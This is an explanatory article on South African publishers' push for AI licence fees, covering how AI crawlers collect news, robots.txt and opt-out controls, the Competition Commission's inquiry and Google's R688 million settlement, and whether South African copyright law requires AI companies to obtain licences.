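# South African publishers' demand for licence fees from AI companies

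## How AI companies collect news and what a licence would cover

A dispute over whether AI companies should pay South African news publishers for their journalism intensified in November 2026. The South African National Editors' Forum (Sanef) warned that Meta, the owner of Facebook, could train AI on local news without paying (Patel, 2026, *Sanef warns Meta could use SA news to train AI*). On 18 November the country's Competition Commission ("the commission") announced a settlement with two of Elon Musk's companies, the social network X and the AI developer xAI. The companies will provide training to publishers but will not have to pay them, according to TechCentral's *X and xAI escape a payout in South Africa's media inquiry* (2026).

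### Why an AI company fetches a news page

An AI crawler is a program that automatically fetches web pages for an AI company. The larger companies run several, under different names, for different purposes. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says in its published list of crawlers that GPTBot collects pages that may go into training data, OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search, and ChatGPT-User opens a page when a user's question requires it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also uses separate crawlers for training and search, which specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* lists as ClaudeBot and Claude-SearchBot.

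To see what each fetch does, suppose a weekly paper in the Eastern Cape reports on its website that the municipality paid R14 million for a water pump that has never run.

During the night GPTBot requests the page and the paper's server sends it. This is a training crawl, so OpenAI may add the text to the training data for its next model. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until it predicts text well, and it uses so much writing that one article from a weekly paper contributes very little. News as a whole contributes more. A factsheet from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, cites an analysis of C4, a Google data set used to train some language models, in which 13% of the text was classed as "News and Media", a broad category that included Wikipedia. Months later somebody asks ChatGPT why rural water projects fail. The pump story may have influenced the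 answer, though it would be hard to say how much. If the model answers only from what it learned in training, it hasn't fetched a page and has no obvious one to link to. The person asking doesn't visit the paper's site, and its server receives no request, because the only fetch took place months before.

OAI-SearchBot collects the same page for a different purpose, to build a search index. This is a stored catalogue of pages that lets a search service find relevant ones quickly. Once the pump story is in the index, a person who asks ChatGPT about municipal spending in the district may get an answer that names the paper as a source, with a link. Some readers will follow the link to the publisher's site.

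A user-triggered fetch happens when someone asks a question and waits for the answer. For example, a resident hears a rumour about the pump and asks ChatGPT whether it is true. ChatGPT-User opens the article, and the model uses its text to confirm within seconds that the R14 million pump has never run. The reply may include a link to the article. The resident may click it to see who reported the story, or may already have everything they wanted.

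OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data and OAI-SearchBot for search, but if a site allows both, OpenAI may use the results of one crawl for both purposes to avoid fetching everything twice. A visit from OAI-SearchBot to such a site therefore doesn't show that the page was left out of the training data.

### What the publisher sees, and what it gets back

Each of these requests normally leaves a line in the server log, a website's own record of every request it receives. Cut down to the essentials, the line for the night-time visit might look like this:

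```
12 Nov 2026 02:14:07   203.0.113.7   /news/water-pump   GPTBot/1.4
```

A website's server log records the time of each visit, the visitor's network address, the page requested, and the user agent, which is the name a browser or crawler gives for itself. That name can be false, because anyone can write a program that identifies itself as OpenAI's GPTBot or as an ordinary browser. OpenAI publishes the addresses its crawlers use, so a site can check whether a visitor using the GPTBot name came from one of them.

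A referral is a visit by someone who clicked a link on another service, such as a search engine or a chatbot. The crawl-to-referral ratio is the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch divided by the number of referrals its services send back. A company that fetches 1,000 pages and sends back two referrals has a ratio of 500 to one.

Search engines copy pages too, and publishers mostly tolerate it. OpenMined's *Why Blocking, Licensing & Pay-to-Access Are Insufficient* describes "a legible exchange" between readers, publishers and search engines in the two decades before AI answers. Google would copy the pump story, show its headline and a line or two of text, and send anyone who wanted the rest to the paper's site. The paper could then show that reader an advertisement or sell them a subscription. Publishers had reason to allow the copying because readers still wanted the article after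 seeing the extract.

An answer given in full removes much of that reason to click, though how much depends on the journalism. One sentence can convey most of the pump story, but a long investigation, or a column that people read for its writer, loses more in summary. The available South African figures suggest that chatbots send publishers little traffic. Davis, in *‘Extraction without compensation’*, cites the commission's count of just under two million visits that popular chatbots sent to 222 local news sites between January and May 2025, compared with 256 million visits to the chatbots themselves. That is less than 1%, but it is a rough measure because people also use chatbots for many things besides news, and publishers could not expect a click from most of those sessions.

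AI crawlers also cost publishers money, because hosting companies commonly charge by data transferred and computing used, whether the visitor is a person or a machine. *The web belongs to the machines now* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that by June 2026 machines were generating more web traffic than people. DW, the German broadcaster, carried the account of one publisher that let AI crawlers in without explicit blocks and saw its infrastructure bill rise by about 20%, to serve visitors that "never click an ad or subscribe to a newsletter". The size of that increase may not be typical, but it is hard to dispute that crawler traffic raises publishers' costs.

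### How robots.txt works

A publisher that wants to turn a crawler away can put a rule in robots.txt, a public text file on its website. Two lines are enough to refuse OpenAI's training crawler:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler. The second gives the part of the site it should not fetch, and a slash by itself means the whole site. A crawler that follows the convention fetches this file, looks for the rules under its own name, and skips the pages they cover.

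Robots.txt works only if the crawler's owner chooses to obey it. The server does not check the file before it responds to a request, so it will send an article to a crawler that ignores the file. Michael Markovitz, who directs a media think tank at the Gordon Institute of Business Science in Johannesburg, called the file "a kind of yes/no gate" and concluded that every South African publisher is exposed, Davis reports. To block crawlers that ignore the file, a publisher needs something that refuses their requests, such as the filtering services that Cloudflare and Akamai sell. In its help page for advertisers, OpenAI treats robots.txt and such filtering as separate layers and says its crawlers stop when robots.txt disallows them.

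A written refusal can still be useful because it creates a dated public record that the publisher did not consent. Davis notes that such records have already featured in legal complaints over scraping in Canada, the United States and Britain. Fewer than a third of South African news sites have refused any AI crawler by name. The records cannot go back very far, because OpenAI published instructions for blocking its crawlers on 7 August 2023 and Google followed on 28 September, according to the Reuters Institute.

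Publishers may not be able to use robots.txt to block fetches that a chatbot's user triggers. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person initiated the request. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that the company's documentation included ChatGPT-User among the agents that robots.txt governs until 9 December 2025, when OpenAI removed that wording. OpenAI's reasoning has some merit, since nobody expects a web browser to check robots.txt before it opens a page. But a person reading a chatbot's summary may not see the paper's name, advertisements or subscription offer, all of which they would see in a browser.

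Google runs both the dominant search engine and a family of AI products. Its robots.txt setting Google-Extended lets a site refuse some of Google's AI uses while staying in ordinary search. The setting covers the training of Gemini, Google's AI model, and "grounding", which means supplying pages to the model as it answers. It does not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. For a long time, a publisher that wanted to keep its work out of those summaries risked having to leave ordinary search as well, which could ruin a site that depends on search traffic. Google finished releasing a separate control to websites worldwide at the end of August 2026, according to Schwartz's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (2026). The test version, described in July in MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* (2026),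 let a site leave the AI features and remain visible in traditional search.

| Control | What the publisher refuses | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot rule in robots.txt | Training at OpenAI | ChatGPT search and user-triggered fetches |
| OAI-SearchBot rule in robots.txt | A place in ChatGPT's search answers | Plain navigational links |
| Google-Extended rule in robots.txt | Gemini training and grounding | Ordinary Google Search and AI Overviews |
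| Control in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners | AI Overviews and other AI search features | Ordinary Google Search |

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each promised to honour a shared robots.txt rule against AI training, which will give publishers a simpler control. An Anthropic engineer drafted the rule. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, gives start dates of 1 February 2027 for Microsoft and early 2027 for Google, but none yet for OpenAI or Anthropic. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI calls the effort voluntary and says it will keep its existing controls in place. The rule covers what a company does with a page after collecting it, so a training crawler that respects the rule will still request articles, as Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and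 OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, and those requests will still appear in the publisher's log.

### What a licence would cover

A licence fee is payment for permission to use journalism in training AI models or in answering users' questions. Whether South African law requires an AI company to get that permission is a question of copyright. A publisher could license an article for either use or both, and could attach conditions about links and credit. The Reuters Institute gives an early example of publishers' interest in each use. The German publisher Axel Springer made a deal in 2023 that let OpenAI answer queries with news from Axel Springer's websites, while the New York Times wanted compensation for training.

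AI companies differ in how they separate these uses. Sasson explains that Google will treat the shared training refusal as a Google-Extended refusal unless the site has set Google-Extended itself, and that Google describes no way to refuse training and keep grounding. A publisher that refuses training at Google therefore also gives up visibility in the Gemini app. Microsoft is introducing separate preferences for training and grounding. Because the technical controls group uses differently from company to company, a publisher negotiating a licence would benefit from a contract that names each use.

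Pricing a licence is harder because the AI company knows more than the publisher about how articles are used. According to the newsletter News Machines, the company can measure which articles it fetches, how often and for what purpose, while the publisher signing the deal sees none of that. This is slightly overstated, because a publisher's server log does show many of the fetches, though not whether the text entered a training run or how many answers drew on it. The log is still the best record most publishers have, and TechCentral's *Before SA publishers can price AI, they need to see it* (2026) presents the argument that a fair deal depends on it.

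AI companies can also get permission without paying for it. In *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026), News/Media Alliance, the American publishers' trade body, objects that Meta's commercial terms of 30 October 2026 appear to require any business that uses Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp through a business account to let Meta crawl its website and use the content to develop Meta's products. Meta removed the word "train" from the terms after publishers objected, but the Alliance thinks the remaining wording is broad enough that this changes little.

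### The South African parties

The large commercial groups, including Arena Holdings and Independent Media, each own several titles and compete for readers with smaller companies such as Daily Maverick, Moneyweb and Maroela Media. Community publishers serve a town or area, and vernacular publishers work in local languages. Both tend to have less technical help than the large groups, and Davis reports that their sites often remain open to AI crawlers. The public broadcaster, the South African Broadcasting Corporation (SABC), also publishes news online. The television licence it has long collected from households is unrelated to the licence fee discussed here. Sanef can press for payment because it speaks for editors and senior journalists, but the publishers own the journalism and would have to sign the contracts.

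The commission, the country's competition authority, can impose remedies on companies, which may appeal to the Competition Tribunal. X and xAI both appealed before they settled, according to *X talks its way out of tougher CompCom remedies* (Mawson, 2026). The commission became involved in the dispute in October 2023, when it opened the Media and Digital Platforms Market Inquiry into how digital platforms, AI chatbots and advertising technology affect the finances of South African news.

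## 2023 to 2025: the competition inquiry and the R688-million settlement

### Why the commission stepped in

South African newsrooms had been shrinking for years. Traditional advertising revenue fell by 40% for print and 47% for the SABC, and half of all journalism jobs disappeared, according to *Commission seeks ‘win-win solutions’ for news market* (2025), the Press Council of South Africa's summary of the inquiry's early findings. Most South Africans could not afford subscriptions, so publishers had few ways to replace the lost revenue.

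The commission examined whether large technology companies were worsening the losses caused by readers' move to the internet. In its notice, *Publication of the Final Report and Decision* (2025), it said it had reason to believe that features of digital platforms might restrict competition and undermine media diversity and the sustainability of journalism. The inquiry included foreign companies whose business affects the South African economy.

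A market inquiry lets the commission examine a whole industry without first accusing one company of breaking the law. The law firm Werksmans explains in *South Africa’s Digital Markets Regime Has Arrived* (2026) that the Competition Act allows the commission to decide whether features of a market harm competition and then take remedial action. The commission can also recommend that the government make changes, but it cannot make a minister carry them out.

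James Hodge, the commission's chief economist, chaired the inquiry, and the media veteran Paula Fray sat with him. Their team sent five rounds of information requests and surveyed business users. It held public hearings in March 2024, then took expert reports and heard evidence in private between June and August. A consumer survey and focus groups followed in October.

The inquiry covered generative AI from the start, but the commission treated it as a question about the future. At the launch, ChatGPT was less than a year old, and the Press Council of South Africa's *Competition Commission launches inquiry into distribution of media content* described a "forward-looking approach" to such tools. The commission did its most detailed financial work on Google Search.

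### What the commission thought Google owed

The commission published its provisional report on 24 February 2025. It concluded that Google's search monopoly had left publishers too weak to bargain for a fair share of the value their news created.

Much of the argument concerned zero-click searches, in which a person reads the results page without opening a website. About 60% of Google searches in South Africa end this way, compared with 30% to 40% on Microsoft's Bing, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank that used the inquiry as a case study. The commission attributed the gap partly to how much information each company chooses to show. That is plausible, though people may also use the two search engines for different things. About 66% of users surveyed considered the extracts an efficient way to decide whether a page was worth opening.

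In *Media and Digital Platforms Market Inquiry (MDPMI)* (2025), the commission used several measures to estimate the value that Google took from publishers or destroyed by discouraging clicks. The estimates for 2023 ranged from R300 million to R500 million.

The published amounts suggest how part of that range came about. The Press Council's summary gives R200 million as the value of referrals to news websites and R800 million as Google's benefit from news. TechCentral quotes the commission's premise that in an equitable relationship "the value would be shared equally". The two amounts total R1 billion, so an equal split would give each side R500 million and require Google to pay publishers R300 million. *Google makes millions from SA media, they must pay* (Goodall, 2025) gives Google's benefit as up to R900 million, which would raise the payment to R350 million.

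Equal sharing is a judgment about fairness, and a different rule would change the amount owed. Daily Maverick (2024) reported that Google told the inquiry publishers were interested in a method the consultancy FehrAdvice had developed for Swiss publishers. That method attributes about 40% of Google's search revenue to news and gives publishers 40% of that share, or about 16% of search revenue. Google called the method deeply flawed.

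The commission proposed that Google pay R300 million to R500 million a year for three to five years, according to TechCentral. The total would have been R900 million to R2.5 billion. It also wanted Google to stop favouring foreign media and YouTube in search results. The commission said it might seek a levy of 5% to 10% on search, social media and AI companies if the technology companies refused to cooperate. It also raised the possibility of making search companies pay for past years, ITWeb reported.

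### What Google counted

Google replied that its own gain was much smaller. In *A sustainable future for South African news requires innovation and collaboration*, it said that Search, News and Discover, its personalised feed of articles, had sent South African publishers 545 million clicks in 2023. It valued those clicks at R350 million and said it had earned less than R19 million that year from advertisements displayed next to news queries. By these figures, publishers gained over R330 million more than Google did.

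| | The commission | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Value of referrals to publishers, 2023 | R200 million | R350 million |
| Google's gain from news | R800 million to R900 million | Under R19 million |
| News as a share of searches | 5% to 10% | About 1% |

The dispute is mostly about how much Google gained, and the difference over the value of referrals matters less. Google's valuation of referrals comes to about 64 cents a click. Even if the commission had accepted that valuation and kept its own estimate of R800 million for Google's gain, an equal split would have required Google to pay R225 million.

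Google's answer depends on a narrow definition of a news search. In its submission, *Our response to the Provisional Report on the MDPM Inquiry*, it counted queries for which Top Stories, a panel of news articles, appeared first on the results page. These made up 0.91% of South African queries in 2024. A search for a mayor's name that returned news halfway down the page would not count. The South African Accounting Academy's summary of the final report, *Competition Commission* (2025), gives the commission's estimate as 5% to 10%.

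But even a wider definition of news searches leaves the total far below R800 million. If 1% of searches earned Google R19 million, and other news searches earned the same amount per search, 5% to 10% of searches would have earned R95 million to R190 million. Most of the commission's figure probably reflects an indirect benefit. People come to Google for news, get used to it, and later make the searches that advertisers pay for.

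This argument has some merit, because Google told Daily Maverick (2025) that it shows no advertisements on the vast majority of searches, so it must have some other reason to answer them well. Google's R19 million figure leaves out that benefit. The benefit is hard to measure, since most people would presumably still use Google to find a plumber if it showed no news. Google maintained that news has no measurable effect on its advertising revenue, and cited recent experience in the European Union. If the same were true in South Africa, the commission's estimate would be far too high.

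Both sides also left out Google's business of placing advertisements on other companies' websites. Daily Maverick (2025) reported that the provisional report put this business's South African revenue at between R1 billion and R2 billion in 2022, and its market share at 80% to 90%. Many sites besides news sites use these services, and the commission proposed separate remedies for the services.

Google's R19 million is therefore best treated as a minimum. The commission's R800 million estimate could be badly wrong, because it depends on how many people would use Google less without news. Neither number helps much in pricing an AI licence, since both concern search and its advertisements.

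### What the commission found about chatbots

In its provisional report, the commission expected ChatGPT, Meta AI, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot to affect news the most because their owners could reach so many people through phones, computers and social networks, The Citizen reported. It proposed letting publishers negotiate with AI companies as a group and opt out of AI summaries without disappearing from search. It also wanted to stop chatbots from favouring the global media companies that had signed content deals. Google objected that the proposed changes to its AI products would break AI Overviews and Gemini.

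The final report followed on 13 November 2025. According to TechCentral, the commission found that AI companies had scraped online news without compensation to train their systems and to answer users' questions. This finding supports the publishers' complaint that AI companies had used their work for free, but it does not establish how much the work was worth.

The commission's evidence suggested modest licence fees for training. It judged that South African journalism was probably "a very small fraction of the total training dataset" (quoted in Bird, 2025, *Five key takeaways from the Competition Commission report into Big Tech*). An AI company could leave out all of it and still have plenty of text for learning English. It would lose more in isiZulu or Sesotho, where there is less text to collect.

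The commission's estimate that news makes up a small share of training data does not measure the value of news in answers. If a resident asks ChatGPT about a broken water pump in the Eastern Cape, the local paper's article may be the only useful source.

The commission counted nearly two million referrals from chatbots to 222 news sites between January and May 2025, against 256 million visits to the chatbots, or about one referral for every 128 visits. Each site received an average of about 9,000 referrals over the five months, or 60 a day, though this average can hide large differences between national titles and community papers.

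Google sent publishers 545 million clicks in 2023, or about 45 million a month, while the chatbots sent about 400,000 a month. The years differ, and the two counts may not cover the same publishers, but these differences cannot explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. At Google's own valuation of 64 cents a click, the chatbots' referrals over five months were worth about R1.3 million, or less than R6,000 for each site.

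The share of news publishers' traffic that comes from AI chatbots may have been rising. According to ORF Middle East, ChatGPT, Copilot and the AI search service Perplexity together sent publishers 0.3% of their South African traffic in 2024. The share in the 2025 count was almost 0.8%, but that count may include other chatbots, so the two percentages are weak evidence of growth.

### What the R688 million consists of

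Google agreed to a package worth R688 million, about $40 million, over five years. Markovitz (2025), in *Media and Digital Platforms Inquiry final report*, sets out the main parts:

| Part of the package | Recipients | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News Showcase | National publishers and broadcasters, including the SABC | R71 million a year for five years | R355 million |
| Digital News Transformation Fund | Small and community media | R38 million a year for three years, then R19 million a year for two | R152 million |
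| AI Innovation Fund | Mainstream media | R45 million a year for three years | R135 million |
| Training | The whole industry | Spread over three years | R11.6 million |

These parts add up to R653.6 million. The remaining R34 million or so presumably covers other support in the package, since TechCentral listed only the main items.

The package included the first R114 million of the Digital News Transformation Fund, which Google had already committed in 2024 and had mentioned in its reply to the provisional report. Without that amount, the package is worth R574 million. The full R688 million averages R138 million a year, less than half the lowest annual payment the commission had proposed nine months earlier.

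Just over half of the package goes to News Showcase, through which Google pays publishers for stories it displays in its news products. That is a form of content licensing, but Google was not buying permission to train Gemini or to write AI Overviews. The AI Innovation Fund supports publishers' own work with AI, and a publisher's share does not depend on how often Google's AI uses its articles.

### What the other companies had to do

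Google was the only company that agreed to pay publishers cash compensation, according to Daily Maverick's *Competition Commission report on Big Tech and media offers scant hope*. The others mostly agreed to give publishers training, tools or better access to their services.

| Company | Main duties in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | Fund the R688 million package, let users choose local outlets as preferred news sources, and give publishers more information about advertising costs |
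| Microsoft | Give five national outlets contracts to show stories on MSN, its news portal |
| Meta | Provide advertising credits, a media liaison office and regular workshops |
| OpenAI | Offer the content controls and opt-outs that it offers in the European Union, with training twice a year |
| X | Open all its monetisation programmes to South African publishers and run workshops, for three years |
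| xAI | Train publishers to use its controls and opt-outs, including those that cover the training of language models |

Some of these duties were worth very little. X's programmes, for example, share revenue with people whose posts attract attention. Mawson reports that four South African publishers that the commission identified had earned a combined $914.25 from one of these programmes. X disputed that these were the only publishers enrolled, but access to such a programme would still not replace much lost advertising.

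The commission required AI companies to help publishers refuse the use of their work, but it did not require any company to pay for using South African journalism in training or in answers. Markovitz describes controls that let a publisher keep its work out of model training, model updates and AI-written summaries. These controls could stop some of the copying, but they would not bring in any money.

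The commission seems to have hoped that payment would follow. Mthethwa, reporting for Reuters, wrote that the twice-yearly training was meant to help a fair licensing market develop. The reasoning is sensible, though limited. Companies are unlikely to pay for articles they can take for free, so a publisher needs an effective way to refuse use before it can sell permission.

But a refusal only gives a publisher bargaining power if the AI company wants the article. Bird quotes the commission as finding "little interest from AI companies in doing content deals with SA news publishers". The companies preferred a handful of deals with large global groups. The commission thought the small size of South African publishers might be one barrier, and recommended that the trade minister let them bargain and sell content together. If AI companies are willing to do without South African news, better opt-outs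 will protect publishers' work without earning them anything.

Another weakness of the duty to match European controls was that it gave South African publishers only what European publishers already had. Google's separate control for AI Overviews, for instance, was still months away.

The commission dropped the proposed levy, which would have raised money from AI companies whether or not they wanted local articles. Markovitz attributes this to American threats of retaliation against digital taxes and to the demands of South Africa's own treasury and legislative process. In August 2025 Donald Trump had promised "substantial additional tariffs" on countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies, while South Africa was still trying to settle a trade agreement with the United States. It is hard to know how much these threats influenced the commission. A levy would have been difficult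 to introduce anyway, because Parliament would have had to pass a law.

Nor did the commission create a framework for licensing training data. That left publishers with whatever claim they had under copyright law.

### A pragmatic result

Markovitz called the outcome "a pragmatic settlement with clear unfinished business". He credited the commission with securing both money and enforceable duties, when a court fight could have taken years. He said the settlement still lacked a licensing and compensation framework for AI, and a remedy for social networks' practice of showing fewer posts with links to news. He is not a neutral observer, since he sits on a Sanef subcommittee and his think tank joined the Sanef-led alliance that made submissions to the inquiry. If anything, those ties make his praise more notable, because the settlement gave publishers much less than the provisional report had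 proposed.

The commission defended the result, which Hodge called "a landmark step towards rebalancing digital markets". Donnavan Linley, a senior analyst at the commission, more modestly described it to Daily Maverick as a "workable agreement". The commission conceded that South Africa was too small to restructure Google's advertising business alone. Google instead agreed to extend to South Africa any structural changes it has to make in Europe or the United States.

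The argument about delay is convincing for the Google money. Newsrooms were closing, and R71 million a year for national media was more useful in 2026 than a larger award might have been in 2030. It is less convincing for AI, because the AI companies had offered no payment that a court case could delay. By waiting, publishers stood to lose only the opt-outs and the training, and they could already get some of the opt-outs by editing a robots.txt file.

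There was also some doubt about enforcement. Markovitz reports that companies must file sworn statements of compliance each year, and that the commission can take persistent offenders to the Competition Tribunal. Yet in a question-and-answer sheet issued with the report, the answer to how the commission could enforce its remedial actions was that "recommendations are not enforceable". Daily Maverick found this far from reassuring. The answer probably referred to the commission's advice to government, since X and xAI would have had little reason to appeal against duties that did not bind them. Their appeals do support the commission's point about delay, since a year passed before the two companies withdrew them in return for lighter terms.

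## Copyright law: whether a licence is needed in South Africa

Under South Africa's current Copyright Act, a company probably needs permission to copy whole articles to train a commercial model, if it does the copying in South Africa. The publishers' biggest legal difficulty is that AI companies do most of their training elsewhere.

### What the Act protects

The *Copyright Act 98 of 1978* (SAFLII, 1978) gives the owner of an original article the exclusive right to reproduce it "in any manner or form" and to translate it. Copying a substantial part counts as copying the whole.

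Copyright does not cover the facts in a news article. The main authority is *Moneyweb v Media24*, a 2016 case in which the financial news site Moneyweb accused Media24, the owner of its rival Fin24, of copying seven articles. The High Court of South Africa agreed with an English court that a newspaper can own its reporter's words but cannot have a monopoly on the story.

The Act also excludes "news of the day that are mere items of press information". The judge took this to include press statements, interviews and anything else that people tell journalists in order to make it public. Anyone may use that information, and an article that only repeats it has no copyright. The judge found that a Moneyweb article about the R23 million sale of a castle in Hout Bay was largely a copy of the estate agency's press release, and that Moneyweb had not shown it to be original. An article about a mining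 executive qualified for copyright because the editor had gone through a long interview and chosen the most important quotations.

If the Eastern Cape weekly found the invoice for the R14 million water pump, visited the site and interviewed residents, its article would be original, though anyone could repeat the price. If the paper had only put a new headline on a municipal press statement, it would probably have nothing to license.

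Originality can be hard to prove. Moneyweb failed to prove it for four of its seven articles, mainly because its journalists said they had used skill and effort without showing what they had added to their sources. Karjiker (2016), in *News Reports And Fair Dealing*, found this result surprising for articles of that length. A publisher suing over thousands of articles would need much better records than Moneyweb had.

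A publisher may also not own the right it wants to license. When a newspaper's employee writes an article, the Act gives the newspaper the copyright for publication in newspapers, magazines and similar periodicals. The journalist keeps the rest of the copyright unless the two have agreed otherwise. Training a chatbot probably does not count as publication in a periodical, so a publisher with old or vague employment contracts might need its reporters' consent before licensing their work to OpenAI.

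### Training on the pump story, and summarising it

A company that copies a protected article without permission needs a copyright exception. The main one is fair dealing, which allows a use if it fits one of the purposes in the Act and is fair. A court considers the purpose first, so a company cannot succeed just by showing that its copying was harmless.

| Exception | Training copy | Chatbot's answer |
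|---|---|---|
| Research, private study, or personal or private use | Possible for a research model, doubtful for a commercial one | The person asking may qualify, but the company makes the copy |
| Criticism or review | No | Only if the answer assesses an article |
| Reporting current events in a periodical, broadcast or film | No | Probably not |
| Quotation that is fair and names the source and any credited author | No | Yes, for short extracts |
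| Reprinting in the press of articles on current economic, political or religious topics, unless the publisher has reserved the right | No | Probably not, since a chatbot is hardly "the press" |

When GPTBot copies the pump story for training, OpenAI's best argument under the current Act is that developing a model is research. The Act does not expressly limit research to non-profit work. But Miggels (2026), in *The Implementation of the Fair Use Exception into South African Copyright Law*, thinks training may fall outside fair dealing unless the system is built for research. That reading seems better for a product such as ChatGPT, but no South African court has decided the point.

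OpenAI could also argue that the paper gave permission by leaving its site open, since the Act lets a court infer a non-exclusive licence from the owner's conduct. Putting an article online invites people to read it, but it is weak evidence of permission to use the article to build a commercial product. The argument would be weaker still against a publisher that had disallowed the crawler in robots.txt.

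A chatbot's answer is harder to challenge under copyright law if it is short. For example, an answer that says "The municipality paid R14 million for a pump that has never run" repeats facts from a news article, and nobody owns those facts. An answer that reproduced most of the article, including the reporter's descriptions and choice of quotations, would probably infringe copyright.

The *Moneyweb* judgment gives some guidance on how much of an article can be copied without a licence. Fin24 had used five paragraphs from one much longer article, which the judge did not consider a substantial part. It had also copied much of another article word for word within seven hours, which the judge found unfair. Karjiker explains that the copy was likely to replace the original for readers. A hyperlink was enough to credit Moneyweb but did not make the copying fair, so a chatbot that reproduces most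 of an article cannot rely on its link to the source.

Even a harmless summary may depend on an unlawful copy, because an AI company copies the article each time it fetches it for a user. The company could argue that it copies on behalf of the user, whose private use the Copyright Act allows. That argument may work for one resident checking a local rumour, but it is less convincing for a company that does the same thing commercially for millions of people.

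### The bill that would change the test

The Copyright Amendment Bill would replace fair dealing with fair use, a more flexible exception similar to the American one. It would allow fair use for purposes "such as" research, teaching, criticism, parody and reporting current events. Because the list is open, an AI company could argue that fair use also covers training.

A court would then consider the nature of the work, how much of it the company used, and why. Commercial use would count against the company, while a purpose different from the original's would help it. The court would also consider the "substitution effect", meaning how far the use replaces the work in its market. Parliament of South Africa's *Wording for Amendments proposed for advert* (2021) already included this factor, along with a duty to name the source and author. A chatbot can name them in an answer, but it is hard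 to see how a company would do so for every article in a training set.

The bill would probably help OpenAI more with training on the pump story than with answering questions about it. A single training copy takes no readers from the weekly and has a different purpose from the article. An answer that tells the resident everything in the article serves the same purpose as the article and may well replace it.

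Parliament first passed the bill in March 2019. President Cyril Ramaphosa sent it back in June 2020, partly because Parliament had not invited public comment on changes to the fair use clause. The Constitutional Court's *Ex parte President of the Republic of South Africa* (2026) records this history. Parliament returned an amended version in February 2024, but Ramaphosa still had doubts and asked the court to rule on it that October.

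President Ramaphosa was mainly concerned that the new exceptions might take property from copyright owners arbitrarily, which the Constitution forbids. He also thought they might conflict with international treaties. On 26 June 2026 the Constitutional Court upheld the fair use clause, finding it clear enough and its limits on owners justified, according to the court's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026). But a majority struck down five subsections that would have let educational institutions copy textbooks and other material too freely.

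Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for AI. Adams & Adams' *Constitutional Court Delivers Landmark but Incomplete Copyright Ruling* (2026) argues that the ruling effectively prevents companies from using the bill to justify commercial training. The law firm points out that the court read "such as" narrowly and treated the substitution effect as mandatory. However, its argument concerns models whose outputs compete with and replace the works they were trained on, and the two sides would dispute in court whether a chatbot does that to a newspaper. Adams & Adams represented one of the outside parties that made submissions in the case.

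*Constitutional Court Judgement on the Copyright Amendment Bill in South Africa* (2026), a summary favourable to fair use, emphasises the court's praise for the fair use clause's flexibility. The judges did not consider generative AI, so whether AI companies need a licence is still an open question. They also left room for people to challenge the clause again once it becomes law.

The president cannot sign the bill until Parliament fixes the education provisions. In October 2026 Blind SA, which campaigns for blind people's access to books, said the trade minister, Parks Tau, still had to decide what to put before Parliament and when (Broughton, 2026, *Blind SA Takes Minister to Court Over Access to World Libraries*). Until a new law takes effect, the 1978 Act and its narrower exceptions apply. This favours publishers, at least for copying within South Africa.

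### Copying on servers abroad

The Act gives copyright owners control only over what others do "in the Republic". If OpenAI copies the pump story to a server in the United States and trains its model there, it has probably not infringed South African copyright, despite the harm to the Eastern Cape paper. Competition law also covers conduct abroad that has effects in South Africa, which is how the commission's inquiry could include foreign companies.

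A South African court can sometimes bring a foreign company before it by attaching property the company owns in the country. In 2004 a Pretoria court attached Disney's South African trade marks so that the estate of the composer Solomon Linda could sue over "The Lion Sleeps Tonight", and the dispute was settled in 2006. A publisher might try the same with an AI company's trade marks, but it would still have to show infringement in South Africa. In *Gallo Africa v Sting Music* (2010), the Supreme Court of Appeal held that South African courts could not hear claims for infringement of foreign copyright, even against a South African company.

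The publisher can still argue that OpenAI has reproduced the pump story in South Africa if the chatbot's answer displays most of it on a resident's phone. The Act makes this harder than it should be, because it was written before the web. It gives owners of sound recordings a general right to control communication to the public, but gives owners of articles no such right. The publisher would therefore have to show that producing the text on the phone counts as reproduction, and that OpenAI did it.

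Publishers might also have a claim over imports. Someone who knowingly brings an article (meaning an object) into South Africa for business can infringe copyright if making it there would have been unlawful. A publisher could argue that an AI model is such an object, in which case it would not matter where the company trained it. This argument might work for a model that people download in South Africa, but ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers and its users never receive the model.

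The High Court in London considered a similar British rule in *Getty Images v Stability AI* in November 2025. Getty, a photo agency, accused Stability of training an image generator on its pictures. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It kept a claim that Stability had imported an infringing copy. The judge accepted that software could count as an article, but ruled that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's pictures. South African judges do not have to follow English decisions, but they often consult them, as the *Moneyweb* judge did.

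### Foreign courts on training

A week after the Getty decision, a regional court in Munich reached a very different result. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT could reproduce much of the lyrics in response to simple prompts, and the court concluded that the model contained copies of them. It held that these copies and ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright, and that Germany's exception for automated text analysis did not apply.

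The two results partly reflect different evidence. Famous lyrics appear on many websites, so a model's training data may include them often enough for the model to memorise them. A weekly paper's pump story may appear only once in the training data, and ChatGPT probably could not reproduce it from memory. The Munich ruling would help publishers most with articles that many sites have copied.

American courts matter most for training itself, because so much of it takes place in the United States. In June 2025, in *Bartz v Anthropic*, a federal judge in San Francisco decided that training Claude on books was fair use. The judge considered the use highly transformative, meaning that its purpose was very different from the authors'. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of pirated books and kept them in a permanent library, and the judge ruled that this was not fair use. Anthropic later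 agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each eligible book, to settle the authors' claims.

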